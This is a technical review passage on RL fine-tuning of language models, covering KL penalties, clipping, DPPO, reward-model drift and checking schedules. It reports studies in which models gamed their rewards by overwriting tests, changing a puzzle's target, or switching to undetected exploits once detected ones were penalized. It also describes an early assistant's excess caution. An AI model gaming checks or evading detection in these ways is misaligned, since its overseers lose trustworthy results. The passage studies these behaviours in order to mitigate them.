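The policy the designers want is the farthest from the starting policy. A preference for solutions near the start helps when the starting policy gives honest answers more often than exploits, and hurts when exploits are more common.

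Gradient training can exaggerate the starting proportion. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setting in which each answer has an adjustable score, its logit, that determines its probability. In the simplest case, raising one answer's logit has no direct effect on the others, and each logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Two accepted answers have the same advantage, so the more common one's logit rises faster. If the example has just three possible answers, exploits make up 97% of the output and correct answers 2% by the time the checker accepts 99% of the output. If correct answers had started out twice as common as exploits, these shares would be reversed.

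*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting policy affects whether a model learns to cheat. Each model received two program files, one containing a Countdown puzzle and the other its test, and could edit both. Training rewarded passing the test, and the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight off-the-shelf models trained with GRPO, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle.

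The researchers then gave the models that had not cheated supervised training on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. Cheating was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but in two of the models it later peaked at 80–90%, and honest performance deteriorated. Llama 3.1 8B received the same data and hardly cheated.

The models also cheated in different ways. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the contaminated examples almost always overwrote the test so that it would pass. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. This fits the idea that training amplifies whichever rewarded behavior the policy can already produce, in this case cheating.

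Penalizing one exploit may lead a policy to the next nearest one. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies trained with GRPO on a flawed reward ended up exploiting it at a high rate. When the researchers penalized the exploits they could detect, the policies switched to ones they couldn't detect.

### Reinforcing behavior the policy already samples

A related informal argument is that training a policy on its own samples with small updates is unlikely to produce a sudden leap to an extreme strategy. An agent rewarded when a test passes could, in principle, take control of the server that records the results. A planner that searched all possible actions for the highest score might choose this, but a policy trained on its own samples gets no reward for something it has never tried. If each update also changes the policy only slightly, training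 should strengthen ordinary strategies that have already worked.

Shang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on certain answers. If those answers are rare enough at the start, training on the proxy for a time T gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Their total variation distance stays below ε if the misjudged answers have a combined starting probability of at most

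2ε / ( Δ · exp(10B²T) )

Here Δ is the largest reward error and B is the largest length of the vectors that describe the answers. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the protection does not depend on which answers happen to be sampled. But it runs out quickly. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the initial probability of the misjudged answers must be below about one in 2.2 million for T = 1, and below one in 49 billion for T = 2. This is a worst-case bound, and real protection may last longer, but its form matches the exponential growth of rare answers under clipping, in that protection lasts longer when the misjudged answers start out rarer.

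A policy can also approach a blatant exploit through milder versions of it. An agent might first skip a slow test, then weaken a failing one, then replace the whole test file. Each change is small and earns a reward before the next becomes common. Because the same weights produce every version, rewarding one can also make the next more likely, even before the policy has sampled it. None of these steps requires strange text, since editing a test file is ordinary coding and the accompanying explanation can be fluent and sound reasonable.

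*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a staged path of this kind in models that could rewrite their tests. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems legitimately, and later tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded. A developer who inspected the outputs during the middle stage would have seen a model that was improving without cheating.

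It is hard to predict from the starting policy how long a rare exploit will stay rare. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted when at least half of the answers in a step were exploits. Policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and some that rarely exploited it at first rapidly began to do so more often. The timing also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Sampling more answers per prompt made policies reach that point sooner, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard.

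We would expect the first of these effects if a policy has to sample an exploit by chance before training can amplify it. These runs averaged roughly 260 answers per step, so a behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 per answer would turn up about once every 40 steps. It is therefore a strong assumption that a long run will never sample a rare behavior.

### Sampling, clipping and the learning rate

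On-policy sampling and clipping are easy to confuse because both keep single updates small. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that on-policy training itself limits the KL of one sufficiently small update. It also notes that, without a KL penalty, clipping separately imposes a limit of order ε², which is about 0.02 nats when ε = 0.2 and every ratio is inside the clipping range. Both limits apply to a single update, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* is about which policy training eventually reaches.

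Clipping can explain little of the low forgetting. Chen and colleagues updated each policy immediately after sampling, which leaves clipping inactive. Shenfeld and colleagues made one or two passes over each batch of language-model answers, and trained the robot with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping. In both papers, ordinary SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also preserved most old skills, even though SFT has no probability ratios to clip.

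The learning rate is a more serious rival explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. The experiments varied the learning rate and, independently, whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. Average scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. Changing which model wrote the text had a much smaller effect.

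This shows that on-policy text alone is not enough to keep a model close to its starting point. It doesn't refute the argument for reinforcement learning, because a distilled model is pulled toward its teacher even when it writes the text itself, while the target in the theorem is always a reweighting of the policy's own answers. *Denser neq Better* reports a similar result for self-distillation, where models trained on their own samples still forgot earlier skills and sometimes collapsed.

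The samples don't seem to need to come from the current version of the model. When Chen and colleagues had SFT models write new training answers only once per pass through the dataset, the models matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing.

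## Stopping and re-checking the reward as the policy moves

A per-update limit adds protection when developers keep checking the policy's current answers against the true reward, because it restricts how far the policy can move between checks. Based on these checks, they can stop training or use the new judgments to correct the reward, so that the validated region moves with the policy.

### How often to check

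Suppose developers have just compared the proxy reward with human judgments on a sample of the policy's answers, and will let the policy drift B nats from that point before they look again. If every step measures δ nats and points the same way, the Gaussian policy moves n²δ nats in n updates. The number of updates between checks is then

n ≈ √(B/δ)

For B = 4 and δ = 0.01, checks should be 20 updates apart if the steps all point in the same direction, which means 50 checks in a run of 1,000 updates. They could be 400 updates apart if the steps pointed in random directions, or 58 if the average cosine between steps were 0.1. A consistent reward error tends to align the steps, so it is safer to plan on 20.

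The choice of B depends on how much reward error developers can accept. Under the earlier bound for normally distributed errors, a drift of 4 nats allows an average error of up to 2.8σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the errors on the policy's answers at the last check. A drift of 1 nat allows up to 1.4σ but requires a check every 10 updates.

Tightening δ doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to cover a given distance. The Gaussian policy takes 100 aligned updates of 0.01 nats to get 100 nats from its start, so a check every 20 updates makes five checks. With δ = 0.001 it takes 316 updates, and a check every 63 updates also makes about five.

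The formula is a rule of thumb, partly because real policies aren't Gaussian. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of one in a million, and each update raises it as far as a hard limit of 0.01 nats on KL(π_old‖π_θ) allows. After 11 updates, the answer makes up more than half of the output. The formula predicts a drift of 1.2 nats, but the KL back to the last checked policy is over 6 nats. The value of δ is also uncertain, because clipping doesn't enforce any particular KL and a per-token limit can let a long answer use up the whole tolerance in one update.

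Measuring the drift is safer than predicting it. Developers can keep a frozen copy of the last policy they checked, log the current policy's KL from it, and check again when that KL reaches B. The per-update limit then restricts how far the policy overshoots B before they react. In the aligned Gaussian case, a policy that has drifted 4 nats after 20 updates reaches 4.41 nats after one more.

### Stopping at the best checkpoint

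*Early stopping* means saving copies of the policy during a run, measuring the true performance of each, and keeping the best. Moderate timing errors lose little of the gain if the true reward follows the smooth curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores. If the peak comes at update 100 and the updates all point in the same direction, their formula gives 85% of the maximum gain at update 50, 92% at update 141 and 61% at update 200. In their experiments, a KL penalty had an effect similar to early stopping, but developers who rely on early stopping must measure true performance to know when the peak has passed.

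That measurement has to be independent of the training reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an easy way to get one. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model. Both models gave similar scores early in training. Later the second model gave lower scores than the first, a sign that the policies were exploiting quirks of the first.

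Splitting the data in half can't reveal errors that both reward models share. If the people who compared answers tended to favor flattery, both models would learn to reward it. The paper's more rigorous test was to save snapshots of the policy during training and have people compare the snapshots' answers. People preferred the later snapshots, but by less than the reward model predicted.

One stopping time may not suit every quality a developer cares about. At an early stage of the same project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too long for harmlessness and not long enough for helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have reduced the excess caution but left the policies even less helpful. They partly solved the problem by raising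 the share of helpfulness prompts.

The size of the policy gradient might warn that a policy is exploiting its reward, without needing human judgments. In 2026 experiments on flat and sharp optima, Ackermann and colleagues found that it rose as a small model began to exploit a judge on maths problems. They caution that this signal could mislead if a reward is both flat and wrong.

### A geometric stopping rule

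*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably prevents true reward from falling, if one fact about the reward error is known. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The proxy and true rewards can therefore be drawn as two arrows in the space of occupancy measures, with an angle between them.

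Training first moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. State-action frequencies can't be negative, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to move along it. The new direction is less aligned with the proxy and may lower the true reward. This explains why the true reward can rise at first and then fall, even though neither reward function changes.

Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Let m be the length of the proxy's arrow and φ the angle between that arrow and the policy's current direction of movement. The proxy return rises by m · cos φ for each unit of distance. The true reward's arrow is at most φ + θ away from the direction of movement, so the true return can't fall while φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. That condition is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ, which gives the rule:

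stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below m · sin θ

Training should stop when progress has slowed to half its maximum possible rate if θ = 30°, or to 17% of that rate if θ = 10°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could compute both rewards exactly. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training once any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

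The rule depends on θ being an upper bound on the real angle. Karwowski and colleagues note that if the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. But the real angle depends on rewards in states that the policy may not have visited yet, so checking the starting policy's answers doesn't give an upper bound. Applying the rule to a language model would also be hard, because the occupancy measure has an entry for every possible next token after every possible text. The theorem may be more useful for deciding when to collect more information about the true reward, which Karwowski and colleagues propose but mostly leave to future work.

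### Fresh judgments during training

The idea of updating the reward during training is older than its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. Meanwhile, the software fitted a reward model to all the comparisons so far and trained the agent against it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward.

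Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every comparison at the beginning. In the robot experiments, both versions used TRPO and 700 simulated comparisons, so the difference in results shows the effect of when the comparisons were collected. The version with only early comparisons performed poorly, which is direct evidence that a per-update limit doesn't make up for an outdated reward model. These agents started from random behavior, so their early clips probably had less in common with later ones than a language model's early answers do with its later ones. In the Atari game Pong, where training didn't use a trust region, early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies.

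Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less often as training went on, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. This schedule suits a policy that changes more slowly over time. If the policy updates stayed the same size and kept moving in the same direction, doubling the gap between checks would quadruple the drift between them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applied the same principle to language models. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its answers, added these to the earlier data, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they collected data from several policy snapshots at once.

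One experiment compared two runs with identical settings to separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data. The first run used about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The second used the same total, split evenly among early models, models that picked the best of several answers, and policies from previous rounds. People clearly preferred the second run's policy.

The total-distance penalty had little influence in this project. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually at most about 0.1. On the paper's reward scale, a 0.1 difference raises the predicted chance that people prefer an answer from 50% to 52.5%. The paper says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

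According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of this assistant and of Llama 2, Meta's language model, typically repeated the cycle every week. That schedule presumably depends more on how fast people can label answers than on how far the policy has drifted.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much such rounds help. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on everyday instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a KL divergence of 200 nats.

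In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL exceeded about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but some overoptimization remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Training it on only the latest comparisons also gave a large improvement over the first round without using more data, so the source of the answers mattered as well as the number of comparisons.

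The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. Their answers had become less varied, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the old and new weights helped on average but failed in the worst cases.

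These results suggest that developers should check the reward before the policy has gone badly wrong, because a late check may fix the reward but not the policy. If the check comes late, they can restart training with the retrained reward model. That model has seen the kinds of answers the previous policy learned to exploit, so the new policy is less likely to be rewarded for them.

### Reusing old judgments

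New judgments are expensive, so researchers have tried to update the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) retrained it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be more likely to write. Each time, they also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy because, they reasoned, the new reward model should be most accurate there.

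They tested this on the TL;DR summarization task, using a gold model as the judge and retraining after every 100,000 samples. For Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 62.9%, averaged over three runs. With reweighting, the win rate was 71.4% after two stages and 73.6% after three.

Much of this gain seems to come from moving the reference. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The weights were also close to 1, because the researchers raised each probability ratio to the power of 0.001 to reduce noise. This turns a ratio of one million into 1.014.

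Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse. The researchers suspect this is because PPO's value function, a network that predicts future reward, has to be relearned each time the reward changes. The schedule that best controls drift may therefore change the reward too often for PPO. Reweighting also can't give more weight to an exploit that never appears in the original comparisons, however often the reward model is retrained.

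A corrected reward can also go out of date. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preference judgments to learn a correction to a faulty reward, then trained new policies on the repaired version. The repaired reward generally worked, but in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than were used during the repair. The paper recommends keeping the two numbers of steps about the same.

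### Penalties written during the run

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) replaced the human checker with a language model. Every five training steps, the model read 32 of the policy's recent answers with their reward scores and looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could then add one penalty to a list, and a second model checked every new answer against that list. Each match lowered the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The software dropped a penalty once no answer in a step triggered it.

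They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, counseling patients and writing stories, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality:

| Task and training reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

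Perfectly timed early stopping would have prevented the decline in the first and third runs. The runs with penalties still did better, even at step 200, so updating the reward improved the results in a way that early stopping could not. All the runs also used clipped updates and a KL regularizer, but these didn't prevent the decline when the reward model was used alone.

The habits were often harmless in a single answer. Under the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". With penalties, the "Okay" habit spread in the same way until the list of penalized habits included it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they found, but training against the new version alone still led to reward hacking. A language model that reads 32 answers will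 miss rare behavior and anything it doesn't recognize as bad, so re-checking the reward this way is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

### When gradual change gives little warning

The case for checking assumes that trouble shows up before it becomes serious, but critics object that behavior can change suddenly. They often cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. Stronger agents earned less true reward in five of the nine cases, and the drop was abrupt in four of those five.

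In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The agents trained with PPO, and its limits on each update did not prevent this.

These abrupt drops appeared when Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, each trained separately, so they don't show that one policy changed suddenly during its own training. The researchers varied the length of training only in an Atari game, where true reward rose at first and then declined. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also from 2022, nevertheless describes such results as evidence that "Reward hacking can occur suddenly" as a policy optimizes its proxy. The results do show that finding no reward hacking in a small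 model is weak evidence that a larger one will be free of it.

Within one run, averages change gradually if each update has a hard limit on how much it can change the distribution of whole answers. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the average true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall by at most 0.071 per update, but these falls can add up. Under the same limit, a worthless answer that starts at one in a million can reach about 80% of the output after 15 updates and 98% after 20, when the schedule above calls for the next check. If the limit applies to each token or action instead, even one update can change the outcome completely, such as making a car wait instead of merging, because small changes to many actions can add up.

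Rare behavior gives the least notice. Suppose a harmful answer starts at one in a million and grows as fast as exact clipping with ε = 0.2 allows, while developers read 1,000 answers every 20 updates:

| Updates | Share of output | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004% | 4% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 77% |
| 60 | 5.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 80 | 92% | 100% |

The developers would probably see one example of the behavior at update 40, which they might dismiss as a fluke, and dozens at update 60. If they missed the check at update 60, the behavior would have taken over by the next check at update 80. The policy moves only about 2.4 nats between those two updates, so a drift tolerance of 4 nats would not trigger an extra check.

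Distance from a policy known to be safe has also been an unreliable warning sign in experiments. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors meant to identify problematic policies by how differently they acted from a trusted one. One detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic task, but only 45% of the time on a simulated response to COVID-19, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, although each test involved only 10 to 23 policies.

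A check that finds no exploitation can also lead developers to relax too soon, as it might have during the honest middle stage of the coding runs in *From Rebound to Remedy*. Deng and colleagues instead try to predict when exploitation will start. Their method, SimHack, sorts a model's possible behaviors on each training problem into categories and uses a few earlier runs to learn how rewards make each category spread. They used its predictions to choose safer orderings of the problems and to identify the problems that contributed most to exploitation. Follow-up training runs confirmed that these changes delayed exploitation. The method requires knowing the relevant kinds of behavior in advance, so it can help schedule checks for a known loophole but is less useful for one nobody has thought of.

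## Why many reasoning and agent recipes keep only the per-update limit

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no penalty on distance from the starting policy. They still limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the samples, and some of the newest enforce that limit more carefully than PPO does. Their developers want the policy to move far from where it started, and the older penalty was not designed to address the usual cause of failure in these runs.

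### Recipes without a reference policy

DAPO, a 2025 recipe for mathematical reasoning, leaves out the KL term because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting distribution anyway. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from 2025, uses ordinary PPO without KL regularization, and a rule checks the final answer. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the term when training Olmo 3, its family of open models. According to Lambert, GLM-5, a 2026 model for coding agents, was trained without it "to accelerate RL improvement".

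Many reasoning and agent recipes drop the penalty on total drift largely because their answers are long. An answer's KL is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a penalty that is small for a short answer can be large for a long one. Suppose the policy differs from the starting policy by 0.02 nats per token and the penalty coefficient β is 0.02. A 50-token summary then has a KL of 1 nat and loses 0.02 of its reward, while a 10,000-token solution has a KL of 200 nats and loses 4. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1, the policy would score higher by staying unchanged and failing every problem.

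Developers can reduce β to compensate, but the penalty then barely discourages exploits. With β = 0.0001, the long solution loses only 0.02. Making a one-in-a-million exploit nearly certain takes about 14 nats, for a penalty of only 0.0014. A single coefficient can't be low enough to allow long reasoning and also high enough to discourage a short exploit.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the KL penalty on agents that use the command line. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapse less severe, but the reward was lower overall, so the final recipe sets β to zero. The reward came from the checkers used in training, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that the penalized policy was worse at the tasks.

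### Which policy Kimi's penalty refers to

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the method behind Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and K2 as an implicit form of KL regularization. The regularization is toward the most recent policy, which changes every round, and not toward the starting policy, so this description is compatible with Lambert's account that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

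The method fits the logarithm of a probability ratio to the reward. For each answer y, it minimizes

( r(y) − b − τ · ln( π(y) / π_prev(y) ) )²

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the sampled answers, and τ sets the regularization strength. The loss is zero when π(y) equals π_prev(y) · exp((r(y) − b)/τ). This is the exponential tilt behind the β/K identity, with τ in place of β. With a fixed reward, the tilts therefore add up without limit over repeated updates.

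Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer a moving reference. They construct a problem in which the starting policy needs at most six samples, on average, to produce the best answer. Plain gradient ascent still makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, because probability first shifts to answers that are better than average but not the best. The average reward rises throughout.

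A penalty toward the starting policy doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak if the final policy is to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the best answer's probability has fallen nearly to zero. Replacing the reference each round allows a strong penalty at every stage without limiting the final policy's reward. But the theory defines the best answer as the highest-scoring one, so if the reward model overrates an exploit, the same result implies that this method leads efficiently to the exploit.

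### Penalties for part of a run

Some recipes use the penalty early and remove it later. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on maths, at first with a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. They dropped the penalty in the next stage, arguing that it would restrict exploration unnecessarily.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to turn questions into database queries, set the penalty coefficient β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Without the penalty, the policy's answers soon became less varied, and accuracy stopped improving early. With the schedule, accuracy kept rising well past that point. The penalty was used here to preserve exploration, which is a different purpose from keeping the policy where its reward is accurate.

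The documentation for Thinking Machines Lab's training service still lists the older concern, reward hacking, along with forgetting and repetitive output, among the risks of training without regularization.

| Recipe | Penalty on distance from the starting policy | Limit relative to the rollout policy |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Clipping with a raised upper limit |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | PPO clipping |
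| Olmo 3 | None | Clipping |
| GLM-5 | None | Masks some tokens' gradients |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 | None | Squared loss that refers to the latest policy |
| Kimi K3 | None | Masks tokens outside a range of log-ratios |
| TMax | None | Masks tokens by estimated divergence |
| Ring-Zero | First stage only | Upper cap on the probability ratio |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, but with periodic reference resets | Clipping |

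### Two engines for one model

At the start of a round, the current policy and the rollout policy have the same weights, but in large systems they assign slightly different probabilities because they run on different software. An inference engine, built for fast text generation, produces the answers, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. The two engines round numbers and carry out operations differently.

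Small differences between the two engines' token probabilities can add up over a long answer. If the probabilities differ at random by about 1% per token, then over 20,000 tokens the training engine's probability for the whole answer will typically differ from the inference engine's by a factor of about four, in either direction.

Agents make the problem worse because their episodes are long and slow. Training continues while older versions of the policy are still generating, which keeps the hardware busy but means some samples are out of date when they arrive. In pilot experiments, Ivison and colleagues saw no instability with fewer than 5 turns per episode, but instability increased beyond 10 turns. Computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch. Lambert, who worked on the same project, concludes that drift from the sampler, rather than from the initial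 model, is now the main cause of failure in such runs.

Tang and colleagues included the penalty toward the starting policy in their first stage as a further safeguard for stability. Their per-update rule caps the weight given to each token but never stops its gradient, so the penalty may have partly substituted for a stricter per-update limit. Training still collapsed once the answers became very long, because their length widened the gap between the engines. Before the next stage, they retrained the original base model on shortened correct solutions from the first stage. This narrowed the gap, and training remained stable without the penalty.

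### Why one token's ratio is misleading

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clipping measures the wrong quantity for language models. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the average of |r − 1|, where r is the probability ratio and the average is over tokens drawn from the rollout policy. Clipping uses |r − 1| for only the sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average when the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of them rare.

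Their replacement, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), compares the sampled token's current probability with its probability under the rollout policy, as recorded by the inference engine. In its simplest form, it estimates the divergence as the absolute difference between the two. DPPO sets the token's gradient to zero if this difference exceeds a threshold δ and the update would increase it, and otherwise leaves the gradient unchanged. The update would increase the difference if the token has a positive advantage and is already more likely than when it was sampled, or has a negative advantage and is already less likely.

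Qi and colleagues give two examples of how the rules differ. The last column uses δ = 0.1, the threshold in TMax, and the clipping range is the usual 0.8 to 1.2:

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Clipping | Absolute difference | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01, positive advantage | 100 | Blocks | 0.0099 | Allows |
| 0.99 to 0.80, negative advantage | 0.81 | Allows | 0.19 | Blocks |

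The rare token's ratio is very large, but the change moves less than 1% of the probability. The common token's ratio is within the range even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

This form of DPPO looks only at the sampled token, so it can still miss changes among the others. In the earlier three-token example, it would estimate a difference of zero because the sampled token kept its probability, even though the other two changed greatly. Another version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens. It performed about as well on competition maths, so such cases may be uncommon in practice.

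The divergence at each token is also a poor measure of how much the probability of the whole answer has changed. If the probability ratio is 1.01 at every token of a 1,000-token answer, the whole answer has become about 21,000 times as likely. *EPIC* (2026) therefore applies the limit to the ratio for all the text up to a given token.

Qi and colleagues derive an undiscounted version of the TRPO guarantee for answers of at most T tokens. If the two policies differ by at most D in total variation at any token, and ξ is the largest possible reward, the error in the surrogate is at most 2ξT(T−1)D². The surrogate can improve by at most 2ξTD, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement unless D is below 1/(T−1). For a 10,000-token answer, that limit is about 0.0001, a thousandth of the threshold in TMax.

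### Training without a limit tied to the sampler

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them, so a collapse can't be due to impossible problems. DPPO came close to 100%. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew, even though the learning rate was very low.

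A limit measured from the wrong policy also failed. Many open implementations recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training engine and limit the distance from those, rather than from the probabilities the inference engine recorded. MiniRL, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this, and it collapsed. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues made only this change to it. The recomputed probabilities already include the difference between the engines, so a limit based on them can't control it.

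Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the damage. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked only updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilize training. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training was no longer stable. They suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability corrupts what it has already learned.

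In larger experiments on models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO. Ivison and colleagues also found that DPPO limited how far their terminal agents collapsed. Sampling 32 answers per task instead of 8 also made training more stable.

### A smoother version of the same limit

DPPO's mask switches a gradient from full strength to zero at the threshold, and it does nothing to bring a token back once it has gone too far. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the mask with a quadratic penalty. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), maximizes for each token

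r·A − |A|/(2δ) · μ · (r − 1)²

where μ is the token's probability under the rollout policy. This is the quadratic rule that Çağatan and colleagues tested, with μ as an extra factor and δ in place of ε. The factor turns a limit on the ratio into a limit on the absolute change in probability.

DRPO multiplies a good token's usual gradient by a weight that shrinks from 1 to zero as the token's probability rises to the limit, and turns negative beyond it, as under the earlier rule. With δ = 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.7. DPPO would keep the gradient at full strength up to 0.7 and remove it beyond that.

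The extra factor matters most for rare tokens. If a good token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the older quadratic rule with ε = 0.2 gives it a weight of −494, which pushes the probability back down strongly even though the distribution has barely changed. DRPO gives it a weight of 0.95. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, DRPO improved both stability and learning speed across several model sizes. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties could do worse because their gradients again depend on the ratio.

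### Stable training and a valid reward

The collapses in these experiments were visible in the training reward. Because the reward on the 1,460 maths problems measured correct answers, a near-perfect reward showed that DPPO was stable. If the checker were flawed, a policy that had learned to exploit it could also have a reward that rises steadily and stays high.

Qi and colleagues also trained two models against a learned reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. Higher reward alone is weak evidence of better quality, since the proxy score also keeps rising during overoptimization. One of the models trained with DPPO won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, with or without a correction for length, which provides some independent evidence of quality. But a single score from another judge model doesn't show whether quality had peaked earlier, or how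 it changed with distance from the starting policy.

Wang and colleagues' work on robust regret instead compared methods on a held-out gold reward, which peaked at 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their own method, which adjusts the reward to allow for its possible errors, peaked at 1.43 without an explicit KL penalty. It uses the measured KL to set how much error to allow for, rather than to limit the policy's movement directly. Peak scores don't show how far each method fell afterwards, but they do compare methods on something other than the training score. The stability experiments on DPPO don't include such a comparison.

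Limits based on absolute changes in probability may even make rare exploits easier to learn. Suppose a single token decides whether the policy uses an exploit, and every update raises its probability by the full 0.1 that TMax's threshold allows. The token reaches 90% probability after nine updates, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a million. Exact clipping would require 42 updates from one in a thousand and 80 from one in a million. Real updates are usually much smaller, and the policy has to sample the token first, but an absolute limit removes the delay that clipping imposes on rare behavior.

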